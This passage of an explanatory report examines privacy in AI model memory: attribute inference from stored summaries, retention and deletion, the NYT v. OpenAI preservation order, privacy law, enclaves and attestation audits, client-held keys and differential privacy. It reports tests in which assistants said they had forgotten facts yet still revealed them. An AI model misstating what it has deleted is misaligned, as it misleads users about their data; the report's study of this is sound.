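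Users had no good way to respond to a wrong assumption. Correcting it revealed the truth, and leaving it alone let the software record it as fact. Refusing to discuss a topic also revealed information. Users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured users. After a refusal, the model became more likely to infer that the user was uninsured, whether or not that was true.

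The researchers gave two of the assistants a short instruction not to state, assume or ask to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it. This cut the share of attributes inferred to about the level without memory, left the replies as helpful as before and kept most of the continuity between conversations. Anonymising the summaries before storage, however, lost most of that continuity. The instruction worked less well against one stronger model, which inferred 58% of attributes from one assistant's records, compared with 62% without the instruction and 53% without memory.

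The main results come from users simulated by Claude Sonnet 5. In a pilot, eight people each held 30 conversations about their own lives and tried not to state any of eight attributes. The model still inferred three to six of the attributes for each person. For all eight people, it made more of its first correct inferences in conversations where the assistant could read its memory than in those where it could not. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

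Even in the simulation, the effect was much smaller than that of keeping a record at all. A model could still infer 53% of the attributes from the records of assistants that never read their summaries. Turning off personalisation while still storing conversations therefore leaves most of the exposure in place.

### The arithmetic of retention periods

A retention period has one advantage over every filter, because it removes dangerous facts without anyone having to recognise them. Once a memory has run for longer than its retention period, the number of entries it holds is

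entries held = entries written per month × months kept

An assistant that writes 25 entries a month and deletes nothing holds 1,500 after five years. If it deletes each entry after 90 days, it holds about 75. Under the third policy in the table, the assistant sorts each month's 25 entries by purpose and keeps 15 for 30 days, 8 for 90 days, and 2, such as an allergy, until the user deletes them.

| Policy | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
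|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 300 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 90 days for everything | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Sorted by purpose | 63 | 159 | 279 |

Sorting entries by purpose keeps the allergy entry, but after five years 120 of the 159 entries are permanent, so the operator should examine most closely what qualifies as permanent. An entry's purpose often suggests when it should expire. For example, Mira's entry about moving in December is of little use by February.

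A 90-day limit would also delete Mira's first breakfast entry before the end of May, so nobody reading her profile the next February could see that the dates had moved. But for several weeks in spring, the profile would still hold both the breakfasts and her preference about Friday middays.

Short retention protects people much better from a single theft or demand than from continuous access. Someone who copied the store every 90 days for five years would get 75 new entries each time and have all 1,500 after 20 copies. An operator can also defeat its own limit by restarting the retention period whenever software uses an entry, since a background process that rereads the whole profile every week would keep any entry from expiring.

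### Summaries that outlive their sources

Deleting entries on time does little if a summary preserves what they said. Suppose an assistant deletes entries after 90 days and updates its summary of the user every month:

1. In June, the software stores "Parents live in Amman" and includes it in the summary.
2. In July and August, it writes a new summary from the previous one and the month's new entries. Amman stays in.
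3. In September, the entry expires and the software deletes it.
4. In October, the software again starts from the previous summary, which still mentions Amman.

The fact now has no source and no expiry date. To prevent this, the software should write each summary only from unexpired entries, then delete the previous summary. A fact drawn from several entries should expire with the first of them, unless the rest support it on their own. At 25 entries a month, nearly one expires every day, so the software would have to rebuild the summary about daily to keep to the limit. A monthly rebuild takes less computation but lets some facts last up to a month too long.

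The assistant's own replies can carry facts forward in the same way. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a model can see only the last five messages. The user says in the first message that they live in Paris. By the eighth message, the model can no longer see the first, but its reply still reveals the location because an earlier reply mentioned it. A limit on age or length fails whenever the software treats a repetition as a new record.

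Ohrimenko proposes recording which earlier messages the model was given when it wrote each reply. When the user deletes a message, the software uses this record to delete every reply that may depend on that message. It can rebuild a summary from the remaining sources. To keep one deletion from removing half the history, the software gives the model only the five most relevant messages.

In a test with 100 invented people, an ordinary assistant with memory still answered at least 96% of questions about facts it had been told to forget. With the tracking system, the figure was 2.5%, close to the roughly 1% that a model without any memory could guess. The system also answered nearly every question about other facts. On a larger set of facts about fictional authors, it was more accurate than the ordinary assistant, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to read. It was less accurate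 on a smaller set of conversations between people, scoring 79% instead of 84% with one small model and 69% instead of 76% with another. The system also doesn't track links between a user's own messages, so if someone deletes "I live in Paris", it may keep "I usually run next to the Seine".

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, treats it as an open question how reliably memory systems can delete everything derived from a deleted source.

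### Deletion layer by layer

A complete deletion has to reach every place where the fact has settled.

| Layer | What the operator has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | Remove the entry and its earlier versions | Software writes it again from the original chat |
| Chats | Remove the message and the replies that used it | Replies in other chats repeat the fact |
| Summaries | Rebuild them from the remaining sources | The new summary copies the old one |
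| Search indexes | Remove the passage's index record and any stored text | The index updates late or not at all |
| Backups | Overwrite them on schedule | Restoring a backup brings the fact back |
| Logs | Delete them after a short fixed period | Error reports and contractors hold copies |
| Trained models | Retrain without the data | The operator deletes the chat but keeps the model |

Products differ in how selectively users can delete their chat history. Ohrimenko found that Gemini let users delete individual prompts but that the remaining replies could still reveal the deleted information. ChatGPT let users delete only whole conversations.

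Search indexes are easy to overlook when deleting data because they don't look like text. To find passages by meaning, software turns each one into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Similar passages get similar numbers, so if the embedding remains after a passage is deleted, someone who obtains it can test guesses about what the passage said.

Operators rarely edit backups, since a backup is useful only if nobody can tamper with it. They usually wait for newer copies to replace the old ones. Until then, they need a list of deletions to repeat whenever they restore from an old copy. That list should identify the deleted entries by number, because listing the facts themselves would collect in one place what users most wanted to hide.

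Data is hardest to delete from trained models. If an operator trains a model on a user's chats, traces of them can remain across the model's billions of parameters. Retraining without the chats removes their influence but is very expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model, but Ohrimenko notes that people may still be able to extract the data afterwards. The practical solution is to keep memories and the chats behind them out of training.

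### Deletion by destroying keys

Operators can use encryption to delete copies that are hard to reach, such as those in backups or held by contractors. The operator encrypts each entry with a separate key and stores the keys apart from the data. Destroying an entry's key makes every encrypted copy of that entry unreadable at once. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so the keys for 1,500 entries take up about 48 kilobytes.

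The number of entries that share a key determines what the operator can delete. With one key per user, the operator can erase a whole profile but not an individual fact. With one key per user per month, it can enforce a retention period by destroying each user's oldest key every month.

Key destruction fails if a copy of the key survives, so the operator can't keep ordinary backups of its keys for years. It also doesn't protect unencrypted copies of the same fact in a summary, search index or log, each of which needs its own key or must be deleted separately. An operator can secretly copy a key before destroying the original, and users have no way to check. Key destruction therefore protects deleted data from later thieves, and from the operator's later owners if the operator was honest when it destroyed the keys.

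### Testing whether a deleted fact still affects answers

The simplest way to check that a fact has been deleted is to ask the assistant for it. When asked directly about deleted facts from ordinary chats, ChatGPT still gave the fact more than a quarter of the time. If an assistant doesn't repeat the fact, that is only weak evidence of deletion, because it may refuse to repeat a fact that it still uses.

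A better test compares two accounts. The auditor gives both the same history, but adds the fact to only one and then deletes it. The auditor then asks both for ordinary help, such as planning a week's meals or writing a letter to a landlord. A judge who doesn't know which account is which reads each pair of answers and tries to pick the one from the account that once held the fact. If deletion worked, the judge should be right about half the time. Guessing would produce 60 or more correct choices in 100 pairs only about 3% of the time.

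*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants forget information when a user asks them to in conversation. It uses pairs of histories that differ only in whether they contain the user's request or small talk in its place. This separates systems that forgot a fact from systems that never stored it. To pass, a system must forget the requested information, resist attempts to extract it, retain unrelated facts and still be able to learn similar ones.

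No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests. Some had no way to act on a request and stored it as another message. Others deleted too much, including a street address nobody had asked them to remove. When users replaced an old fact with a new one, the systems often gave the new one but revealed the old one when pressed. The pass mark was strict, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact could fail a request. The systems were also memory components for developers, tested without a delete button, so the result doesn't apply directly to the controls in ChatGPT or Claude. It does suggest that an assistant's reply of "I've forgotten that" is weak evidence that the information is gone.

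Facts can also survive as clues in messages that never state them. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long, invented message histories, with about eight messages of indirect evidence for each. One secret was that a company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. A contract named the firm, a filing named its owner, and other messages identified her husband and his job.

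The team deleted the messages that stated each secret. In a store that kept every message word for word, a model using the normal search could still answer 57% to 60% of questions about the secrets, down from over 90%. Given all the remaining evidence, it answered at least 96%. Deleting ten more messages chosen by a model reduced this, but across five kinds of memory, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable. Deleting the right three messages would have been enough for a typical secret, but the search often failed to find them.

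Handing over the evidence shows what someone who knew where to look could learn from the store. The team wrote that evidence to point to the secret, so real histories may contain fewer clues.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, which overrode deletion for most ChatGPT users. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order covered temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own software (Willison,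 *5th June 2025*, 2025). OpenAI had previously kept both for 30 days.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the order an "overreach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. OpenAI also argued that complying would require major engineering work and conflict with laws such as the GDPR. Judge Sidney Stein rejected these objections, noting that the company's terms of service allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons, according to Dataconomy.

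The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved this on 9 October in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving outputs from certain accounts. OpenAI said in a 22 October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding that the company keep a set of user data from April to September.

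The order required OpenAI to keep the logs, not to publish them or give them to the newspaper. But a chat about an illness that a user deleted in June 2025 could still exist in October, though the user had reason to expect it to be gone by July and had no part in the lawsuit.

A shorter deletion period would have reduced what the order could reach. When the order arrived on 13 May, OpenAI could still have held chats that users had deleted since about 13 April. With a seven-day period, it would have held only those deleted since 6 May. Data sent after such an order is safe only if the operator never receives it in readable form. No deletion period protects it, and neither does destroying encryption keys, because a court can order a company to keep the keys.

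### Duties under European and Californian law

The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. It forbids using data about health, religion, sexuality and other special categories unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. People can ask a company to erase their data, and it must do so without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data or they withdraw the consent it relied on. The exceptions include data needed for legal claims.

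California's privacy law, the CCPA, covers larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. They may collect and keep data only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. They must tell people how long they intend to keep each category of data, or how they decide. People can ask a business to delete the personal information it collected from them. If some of that information is in a backup, the business can wait to delete it there until the backup is restored or next used for certain purposes, such as a sale.

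In their November 2026 note on assistant memory, Loomba and Leong argue that saved memories may be treated legally as an ordinary database of personal information, with duties to provide access, correct errors, delete data and limit retention. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so a false entry about a user's allergy can create legal problems as well as endanger the user. The CCPA counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information, and Californians can ask a business to correct them. Whether they can have inferences deleted is less certain, because the right to deletion covers information collected *from* the person, and a company might argue that it produced the inference itself.

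Neither law sets a specific retention period for assistant memory. An operator that keeps entries for five years has to explain why its purpose requires that. The possibility that an entry might help the assistant is a weak reason to keep it if the assistant has not used it in a reply since the first month.

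## Choosing where memory is stored and who can read it

An operator that keeps memories has to decide where to store them and who holds the encryption keys. Encrypting them in storage protects them only partly. A language model needs readable text, so some machine has to decrypt part of Mira's profile whenever her assistant uses it. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted, but they need too much computing power to be practical for AI models, as nyudetail explains in *AI Assistants*.

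### One request through four arrangements

In her second February, Mira asks for the same breakfasts as last year. To answer, her assistant needs last year's entry about very early breakfasts.

When memory is stored in readable form on the operator's servers, Mira's phone sends the request over an encrypted connection, so anyone listening on the network can't read it. The operator's software decrypts the request, looks up the entry and gives both to the model. Staff with access to the database can read the entry at any time, and so can a thief who copies the database.

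An operator can instead encrypt the database and keep the keys. The operator's software must then fetch a key from a separate system before it can read an entry, but everything else works as before. This prevents someone who steals only a disk or a backup from reading the data, but it doesn't stop the operator or an attacker who takes over software with permission to fetch keys.

With client-held keys, the server stores an encrypted copy of Mira's profile that only her devices can decrypt. Her phone downloads the profile, decrypts it and picks out the breakfast entry. It then sends the entry and her request to a secure enclave, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave is server hardware that processes data while keeping it unreadable to the server's owner. The model runs inside the enclave, which returns an encrypted reply. If the conversation produces a new entry, the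 phone encrypts and uploads it.

The phone can also do everything itself, by searching its own copy of the profile and running a smaller model.

| Arrangement | Who can read stored memory | Who can read it during use | What outsiders or the operator can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable storage | The operator; a thief with the database | The operator | The operator sees everything |
| Encrypted, operator's keys | The operator; a thief with the database and keys | The operator | The operator sees everything |
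| Client-held keys and an enclave | Anyone with the user's key | Only the program in the enclave, if the hardware holds | Account, timing, amount of data, tool calls |
| On the device | Anyone who can unlock the device | The same | Tool calls |

The times at which someone uses an assistant can reveal a lot about them. If Mira opens hers before dawn throughout Ramadan two years running, the times alone suggest that she is fasting. Her phone could hide part of this pattern by synchronising her profile at fixed hours and always uploading the same amount of data, but it can't hide when she asks a server for an answer.

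Tool calls, such as web searches and bookings, send data outside the protected area in every arrangement. If the assistant looks up mosques near Mira's new flat, the search engine receives the query even when the model runs on her phone.

Client-held keys also prevent an operator from maintaining memory overnight with a process like OpenAI's dreaming, because the operator can't decrypt the profiles. The phone has to do the work or send the profile to an enclave that does it. The profile fits easily on a phone, since 1,500 entries of 100 characters each take up about 150 kilobytes, less than a typical photo.

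### How an enclave proves which program it runs

Mira's phone needs a reason to trust a machine that it can't inspect. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, lists three properties that such a machine must have together: nobody can copy data off it, it runs exactly the software the user expects, and the user's app can check its state from a distance. That check is called attestation. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe one version for Nvidia chips, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, describes another in detail. Meta's version works roughly like this:

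1. When the server starts, its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
2. The phone asks for a connection and sends a random number.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys for the connection. The processor signs a report that covers the software's fingerprint, the random number and the public key, using a signing key that depends on a secret built into the chip.
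4. The phone checks the signature against the chip maker's root key, which is built into the app. A valid signature means that a genuine chip produced the report. The random number means that the report is new, and the public key lets the phone encrypt data that only this enclave can decrypt.
5. The phone checks that an outside company has recorded the fingerprint in a public log. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

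This proves which program is running but not what the program does. An operator could write software that copies every message to another server, and the attestation would still be valid. Independent researchers therefore need to read the code and confirm that it produces the logged fingerprint. The operator would also have to log any special version it made for Mira alone, and researchers could ask what it was for.

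Meta's log has some weaknesses. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps it as a simple list without a Merkle tree, the mathematical structure that would let anyone check that no entry had disappeared, so users have to trust Cloudflare as well. Meta gives eligible researchers its programs but keeps its models and system prompts private, so outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but not how. Meta updates the base software about once a week and may hold back versions with unannounced security fixes, typically for up to 90 days, so researchers may receive a version long after Meta has replaced it.

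Anything left out of the fingerprint can defeat the proof. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's audit before the launch. The company found 28 problems, eight of them serious. For example, the enclave loaded a configuration file after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest employee could have used the file to load code that logged every message, and phones would still have accepted the attestation. The attestation report also lacked the random number in step 2, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have copied its report and keys and impersonated it indefinitely.

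Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The audit is good evidence that outside review works. But Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same mistakes, and most users have no way to tell whether the company they use has made them.

### Enclaves at Apple, Google and Meta

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the models on its devices. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review of the design, warned that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". A dishonest Apple could have signed a false report about its own servers.

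In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component there that could leak user data needs attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors, so forging the attestation would require compromising both. Apple also keeps a ledger of approved machines and says it will publish all the programs they run. But Apple's devices trust any software Apple approves, and Apple was still phasing in the full protections that summer.

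Google's Private AI Compute, launched in 2025, runs its language models on Google's own chips. Google says that administrators can't get into the running software. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system but did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that protects other parts of it. NCC also found that the timing of traffic through the relay, a server that hides users' internet addresses from Google, could sometimes be used to identify users. Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the relay at once (The Hacker News, 2025), although this protects users less at hours when few people are awake.

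Meta's Private Processing uses a relay too. An outside company, Fastly, can see a user's internet address but not the request, while Meta receives the encrypted request without the address. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that an earlier NCC review noted that this anonymity fails if the two companies cooperate. In the design described in the latest white paper, replies can also return through WhatsApp's chat servers, which presumably must know which account should receive them.

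In May 2026 Meta announced that it would use Private Processing for Incognito Chat, which lets users talk to Meta AI without Meta being able to read the conversation. Incognito Chat runs web searches without linking them to the user's identity, and users can turn web search off. The conversation disappears when the user leaves the chat. Private Cloud Compute is also stateless, so it keeps nothing from one request to the next. These systems protect data during use but don't provide persistent memory.

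Incognito Chats could support memory stored on the phone without major changes to the enclave. During a chat, the phone already sends the conversation so far with every request, because the server does not retain it. The phone could send stored memories in the same way. Christakis and Swire note that memory on users' own devices is possible in theory, but leave open whether Meta will develop a confidential version.

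### Client-held keys at the end of 2026

As of the end of 2026, none of the five leading assistants is known to offer client-held keys for memory. OpenAI has come closest to promising something similar. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reports that Altman told reporters in August 2025 that the company was "very serious" about encryption, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline. That November, OpenAI put client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages on its "long-term roadmap". OpenAI did not mention memory in either statement. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 ChatGPT's desktop app stored conversations on the user's computer by default, but memories were still stored in the cloud.

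Confer, an independent assistant created by Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, shows that the storage part is feasible. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says that Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device generates and stores, and that people with the necessary skills can check which code its server runs. Users can decrypt all their earlier chats by logging in on any of their devices, according to *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*. An operator could store memory entries and summaries in the same way.

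In March 2026 Marlinspike said he would also integrate Confer's privacy technology into Meta AI (quoted in Muffett, *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*). A large operator may therefore soon have most of the parts it needs to keep profiles it can't read, though it's unclear whether it would want to.

### Hiding sensitive words before they leave the device

An operator that wants to keep memory in the cloud can instead hide private details from the cloud. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a small model on the user's device looks for private details in each message and replaces them with labels. If a user writes an email address, the cloud receives something like "email 1". The device stores the real address in a local table and puts it back when a reply contains the label. The address keeps the same label over time, so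 the cloud can build a memory around the label.

MemPrivacy sorts information into four levels. The lowest covers general preferences and habits, which the cloud receives unchanged. The second covers details that identify someone, such as a name or address. The third covers facts whose exposure could do serious harm, such as medical records and religion. The highest covers passwords and other secrets that a thief could use immediately. Users can hide all three upper levels or only the highest.

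The researchers tested three memory systems made for developers by asking 615 questions about the conversations of 40 invented users. The table shows the share of correct answers when all three upper levels were hidden.

| Memory system | Nothing hidden | MemPrivacy's labels | Labels without a type, such as "mask 1" | Details replaced by asterisks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 38.7% |
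| Mem0 | 68.6% | 67.9% | 63.9% | 26.8% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 37.9% | 33.9% | 21.6% |

MemPrivacy lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points here, and by at most 1.6 points on a second set of questions. A loss of 1.3 points is only eight questions out of 615, so the true loss could be close to zero or a few points. The advantage of labels over asterisks is far too large to be chance. It arises partly because the details are restored on the device, and partly because labels indicate to the cloud model what kind of detail is missing.

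The evidence on privacy is much weaker. Chen and colleagues define the risk as the chance that an attacker can recover a private detail, but they didn't test an attack. They measured how well the small model finds and classifies private details. Its best version scored 86% on the main test and 94% on the second, which had fewer private details per conversation. These scores combine missed details with wrong labels, so they don't show how many details reached the cloud. But each invented user in the main test disclosed about 750 private details, so missing 5% would expose about 37.

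MemPrivacy would also do little to hide Mira's religion. It would hide her street and her friend's HIV medication, if the model recognised them, but early breakfasts are a habit, which belongs to the lowest level. Labels can also give facts away. A conversation about bread, stomach pain and "medical condition 1" leaves little doubt about the condition. Without such clues, the cloud model can't plan a suitable lunch, because it has no information about what to avoid. Most of the value in the tests came from remembering details, which a device can restore even if the cloud model has only the labels.

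The device needs to be fast as well. The small model took about two seconds per message on the main test and less than half a second on the other, but it ran on a data-centre chip, and a phone would probably be slower.

### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, and the operator or its data-centre provider has the easiest access. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by attaching equipment between the processor and its memory. AMD doesn't promise protection from some attacks that infer secrets from how a processor uses its cache, a small store of recently used data. Meta acknowledges that the graphics chips it uses don't encrypt their own memory or, in some configurations, the links between chips, but argues that the links are too fast for any listening equipment now on sale. That protects against an ordinary criminal,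 but perhaps not a government that can build its own equipment.

The chip maker is another weak point. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) observed that the chip maker holds the keys and could share access, willingly or because it was forced to. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors reduces this risk.

The other main defence is to stop attackers from choosing their victims. If an insider can't direct Mira's requests to a compromised server, they must compromise many servers or wait for one of her requests to reach a compromised server by chance. Suppose an insider has compromised one server in 1,000 and the system picks a server at random for every request. After 1,000 requests, Mira has a 63% chance of having reached the compromised server at least once. Memory increases the harm because the insider would see everything her phone sent from her profile as well as the conversation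 itself. The phone should therefore send only the entries that a request needs, never the whole profile.

Critics think these defences don't go far enough. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg's summary of an article for the ACLU, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta. Tech Policy Press describes research that found enclaves insufficient for the strict confidentiality that end-to-end encryption promises. Christakis and Swire agree that enclaves don't match end-to-end encryption, but consider them the closest equivalent for a model too large to run on a phone. An enclave is still clearly better than servers an AI company can read freely, because an employee would need to mount an expensive attack to see data they could otherwise read quietly.

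### Changed software and leaky apps

Attestation covers the server, but the user's key is on the phone, in an app the operator usually writes. An update could send Mira's key to the operator the next time she opened the app, and a government might be able to order such a change. Using the assistant in a web browser is riskier, because the browser can receive new code on every visit.

An operator can make it harder to change an app secretly by publishing the app's code and logging every version, as Meta does for its servers. Researchers must also be able to rebuild the app from the published code and get an identical result. Trail of Bits found that Meta's server software was still difficult to reproduce fully.

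Even without these measures, client-held keys slow an operator that wants to misuse its data. An operator that holds the keys itself can decrypt every profile in an afternoon, including those of people who left years ago. If the keys are on users' devices, the operator has to change its app to collect them, and it gets each key only when a user installs the update and opens the app. People who have deleted the app stay protected unless a copy of their key exists elsewhere.

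An app can also expose conversations even if its encryption keys are secure. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites and apps of nine well-known AI services. Several of the companies sent conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to advertising and tracking firms, often with an identifier that could link them to a particular user. Some also gave conversations public web addresses with no access control, so a tracker that received the address could read the whole conversation. An enclave doesn't protect text that trackers collect from the user's own screen, so designers should keep trackers out of any app that displays memory.

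### Lost keys

If the only key is on Mira's phone and she loses the phone, her memory entries are gone for good. The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the key on a second device. She could also print a recovery code, but she could lose that too.

Letting Mira recover the key with a six-digit PIN is more convenient but risky. An attacker who had copied the encrypted key and could try 1,000 PINs a second would get through all million possibilities in 17 minutes. To prevent this, the operator would need hardware that permits only a few attempts, and Mira would have to trust that hardware as she trusts an enclave. If the operator keeps a spare key for emergencies, it can decrypt her memory itself.

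Losing memory is less serious than losing photos or messages, because an assistant can relearn a user's preferences within weeks. Memory is therefore well suited to encryption with keys that only the user holds. An operator could make recovery optional and warn users that if they decline it, nobody can restore their entries. It should also let users revoke a stolen phone's access and replace the key, though neither step helps if the thief has already read the profile.

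### Weaker models on the device

Running everything on the device removes the need to trust a server. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, find AI features less concerning when the device does all the computing. But phones can only run fairly small models. According to iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*, Apple's most capable on-device model in 2026 needs 12 GB of memory, which limits it to recent, expensive devices, and Apple sends complex reasoning and multi-step tasks to the cloud. A phone that can suggest Mira's breakfasts may do badly at her visa paperwork, the task for which she most needs both privacy and a good answer.

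A compromise is to store memory on the device and send only relevant entries to a larger model in the cloud. This helps much less if the operator can read and keep the requests. If each request carried five entries picked at random from 1,500, the operator would have received about 96% of them after 1,000 requests. Real software would send some entries often and others never, so the operator would receive fewer entries, but those most relevant to Mira's life. Local storage therefore also needs an enclave or a very short retention period for requests.

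### Abuse that the operator can no longer see

Operators read some conversations to catch people who are planning violence, abusing children or writing malicious software. An operator that can't read conversations can't catch them this way. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta instead trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate software inside the enclave to check both requests and replies. The software can block an answer, direct a suicidal user to help or temporarily lock out someone who keeps trying to get around the rules. Meta learns none of this unless the user reports the conversation.

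These measures can stop an assistant from helping, but they don't warn anyone. OpenAI faces wrongful-death lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge case of February 2026, in which it made no referral to the police. With an enclave like Meta's, OpenAI would have had nothing to refer. It might also have been harder to sue, since such cases depend largely on what a company knew or should have known. Christakis and Swire think accountability would have to shift to how the company designed its safety software. They also doubt that investigators would be left helpless, because location records, device data and cloud backups would still be available.

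The International Center for Law & Economics considers the main benefit to be that the operator can't see the data, since Meta can't sell or hand over what it doesn't know. But operators may later remove this protection. Five days before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages. It said few people had used the option, but some outside analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

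OpenAI has described a compromise in which automated systems would look for problems and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers, according to Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025). This requires a way for readable text to leave the protected system, and whoever controls the software could later let more text out. Also, if the system wrongly flagged only one user in 10,000 each week, an assistant with a billion weekly users would send the chats of 100,000 innocent people to reviewers.

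The conflict is less severe for stored memory than for live conversations. Someone planning an attack has to ask the assistant for help, and the operator can check that request without reading five years of entries about meals and relatives. The operator could therefore use client-held keys for memory while keeping recent requests readable for a few days to detect abuse. Reviewers would see any memory entries sent with those requests, but they couldn't open the rest of the profile. They would miss some patterns that appear only over months, such as a growing fixation on a former partner, because finding them requires the same long record that makes the profile dangerous.

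## Adding noise to statistics drawn from users' memories

An operator can use Mira's memory to answer her, or combine it with everyone else's to learn how people use the assistant. Even an operator that can't read any individual profile will want to know which features people use and what they ask about. It can add noise to those totals, as was done with the 2020 census tables, to limit what they reveal about any one user. Adding the same noise to Mira's own memory would make it useless for helping with her breakfasts.

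### Why noise spoils a personal memory

Suppose an assistant has to act on one yes-or-no fact, such as whether its user eats meat. It should get this right at least 95% of the time, both for people who eat meat and for people who don't. Differential privacy allows a change in one person's data to make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Take the result "suggests a meat dish":

1. For a user who eats meat, the probability of this result must be at least 0.95.
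2. For a vegetarian, it must be at most 0.05.
3. The two users differ only in this fact, so 0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0.05.
4. Therefore e^ε is at least 0.95/0.05 = 19, and ε is at least 2.94.

This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so it applies to every differentially private method. With ε = 0.1, an assistant could be right at most 52.5% of the time for both groups, barely better than chance. An assistant needs to be more accurate about allergies than about food preferences, and 99.9% accuracy requires an ε of at least 6.9.

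The total ε grows with each added fact. If mistakes about different facts are independent, ten facts at 95% accuracy need ε of at least 29.4, compared with about 18.2 for the 2020 redistricting data. At 29.4, changing Mira's profile could make a result 6 trillion times as likely, so the guarantee would be worthless. Chen and colleagues, who designed MemPrivacy's labels for private details, also ruled out noise for personal memory because it distorts the preferences and relationships that a memory must keep accurate.

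### Protecting users from one another

Ordinary differential privacy is too strict here because it counts Mira's own answers among the results that must reveal almost nothing about her. Joint differential privacy leaves them out. Write M₋ᵢ(x) for everything the system shows to everyone except user i. For every user i, every two versions of the data x and x′ that differ only in that user's data, and every set of possible results E,

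P(M₋ᵢ(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M₋ᵢ(x′) ∈ E)

The assistant can therefore use Mira's exact profile when it answers her. The limit applies to what all the other users could learn about her, even if they pooled the answers they received.

An assistant that never uses one person's data in another person's answers meets this definition with ε = 0 and no noise. Privacy is harder to protect when the operator wants the assistant to learn from everybody, for instance by suggesting recipes that people with similar tastes have liked. Someone who knew a few of Mira's unusual tastes could open an account, pretend to share them and see what else the assistant suggested. If nobody else shared those tastes, the suggestions would come from Mira's history.

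The operator could prevent this as follows:

1. It counts how often users who liked one recipe also liked another, with a cap on how much each user can add to the counts.
2. It adds noise to the counts and gives the noisy table to every user's assistant.
3. Mira's assistant combines the table with her exact profile to choose a recipe.

Only the noisy table carries information from one user to another, so its ε is also the ε of the whole system. A pairing that thousands of users share is still detectable despite the noise, which hides any pairing that only Mira contributed.

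Joint differential privacy does not protect against a thief who opens Mira's account, or an operator that computes the counts from readable profiles. It also applies only if Mira alone sees her answers. If her assistant puts a remembered fact into an email to a colleague, the guarantee no longer covers what the colleague can learn.

### Usage reports without a guarantee

Companies already study conversations in bulk. For OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, automated tools sorted 1.5 million conversations into categories without researchers reading any messages. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards as a filter that removes personal details, fixed lists of categories, and a rule that published results must combine at least 100 users.

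Anthropic's system, Clio, discovers its own categories. As *Clio* (2024) and later descriptions explain, it works roughly like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes, for example, what the user wanted, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar notes.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and short description for each remaining group.
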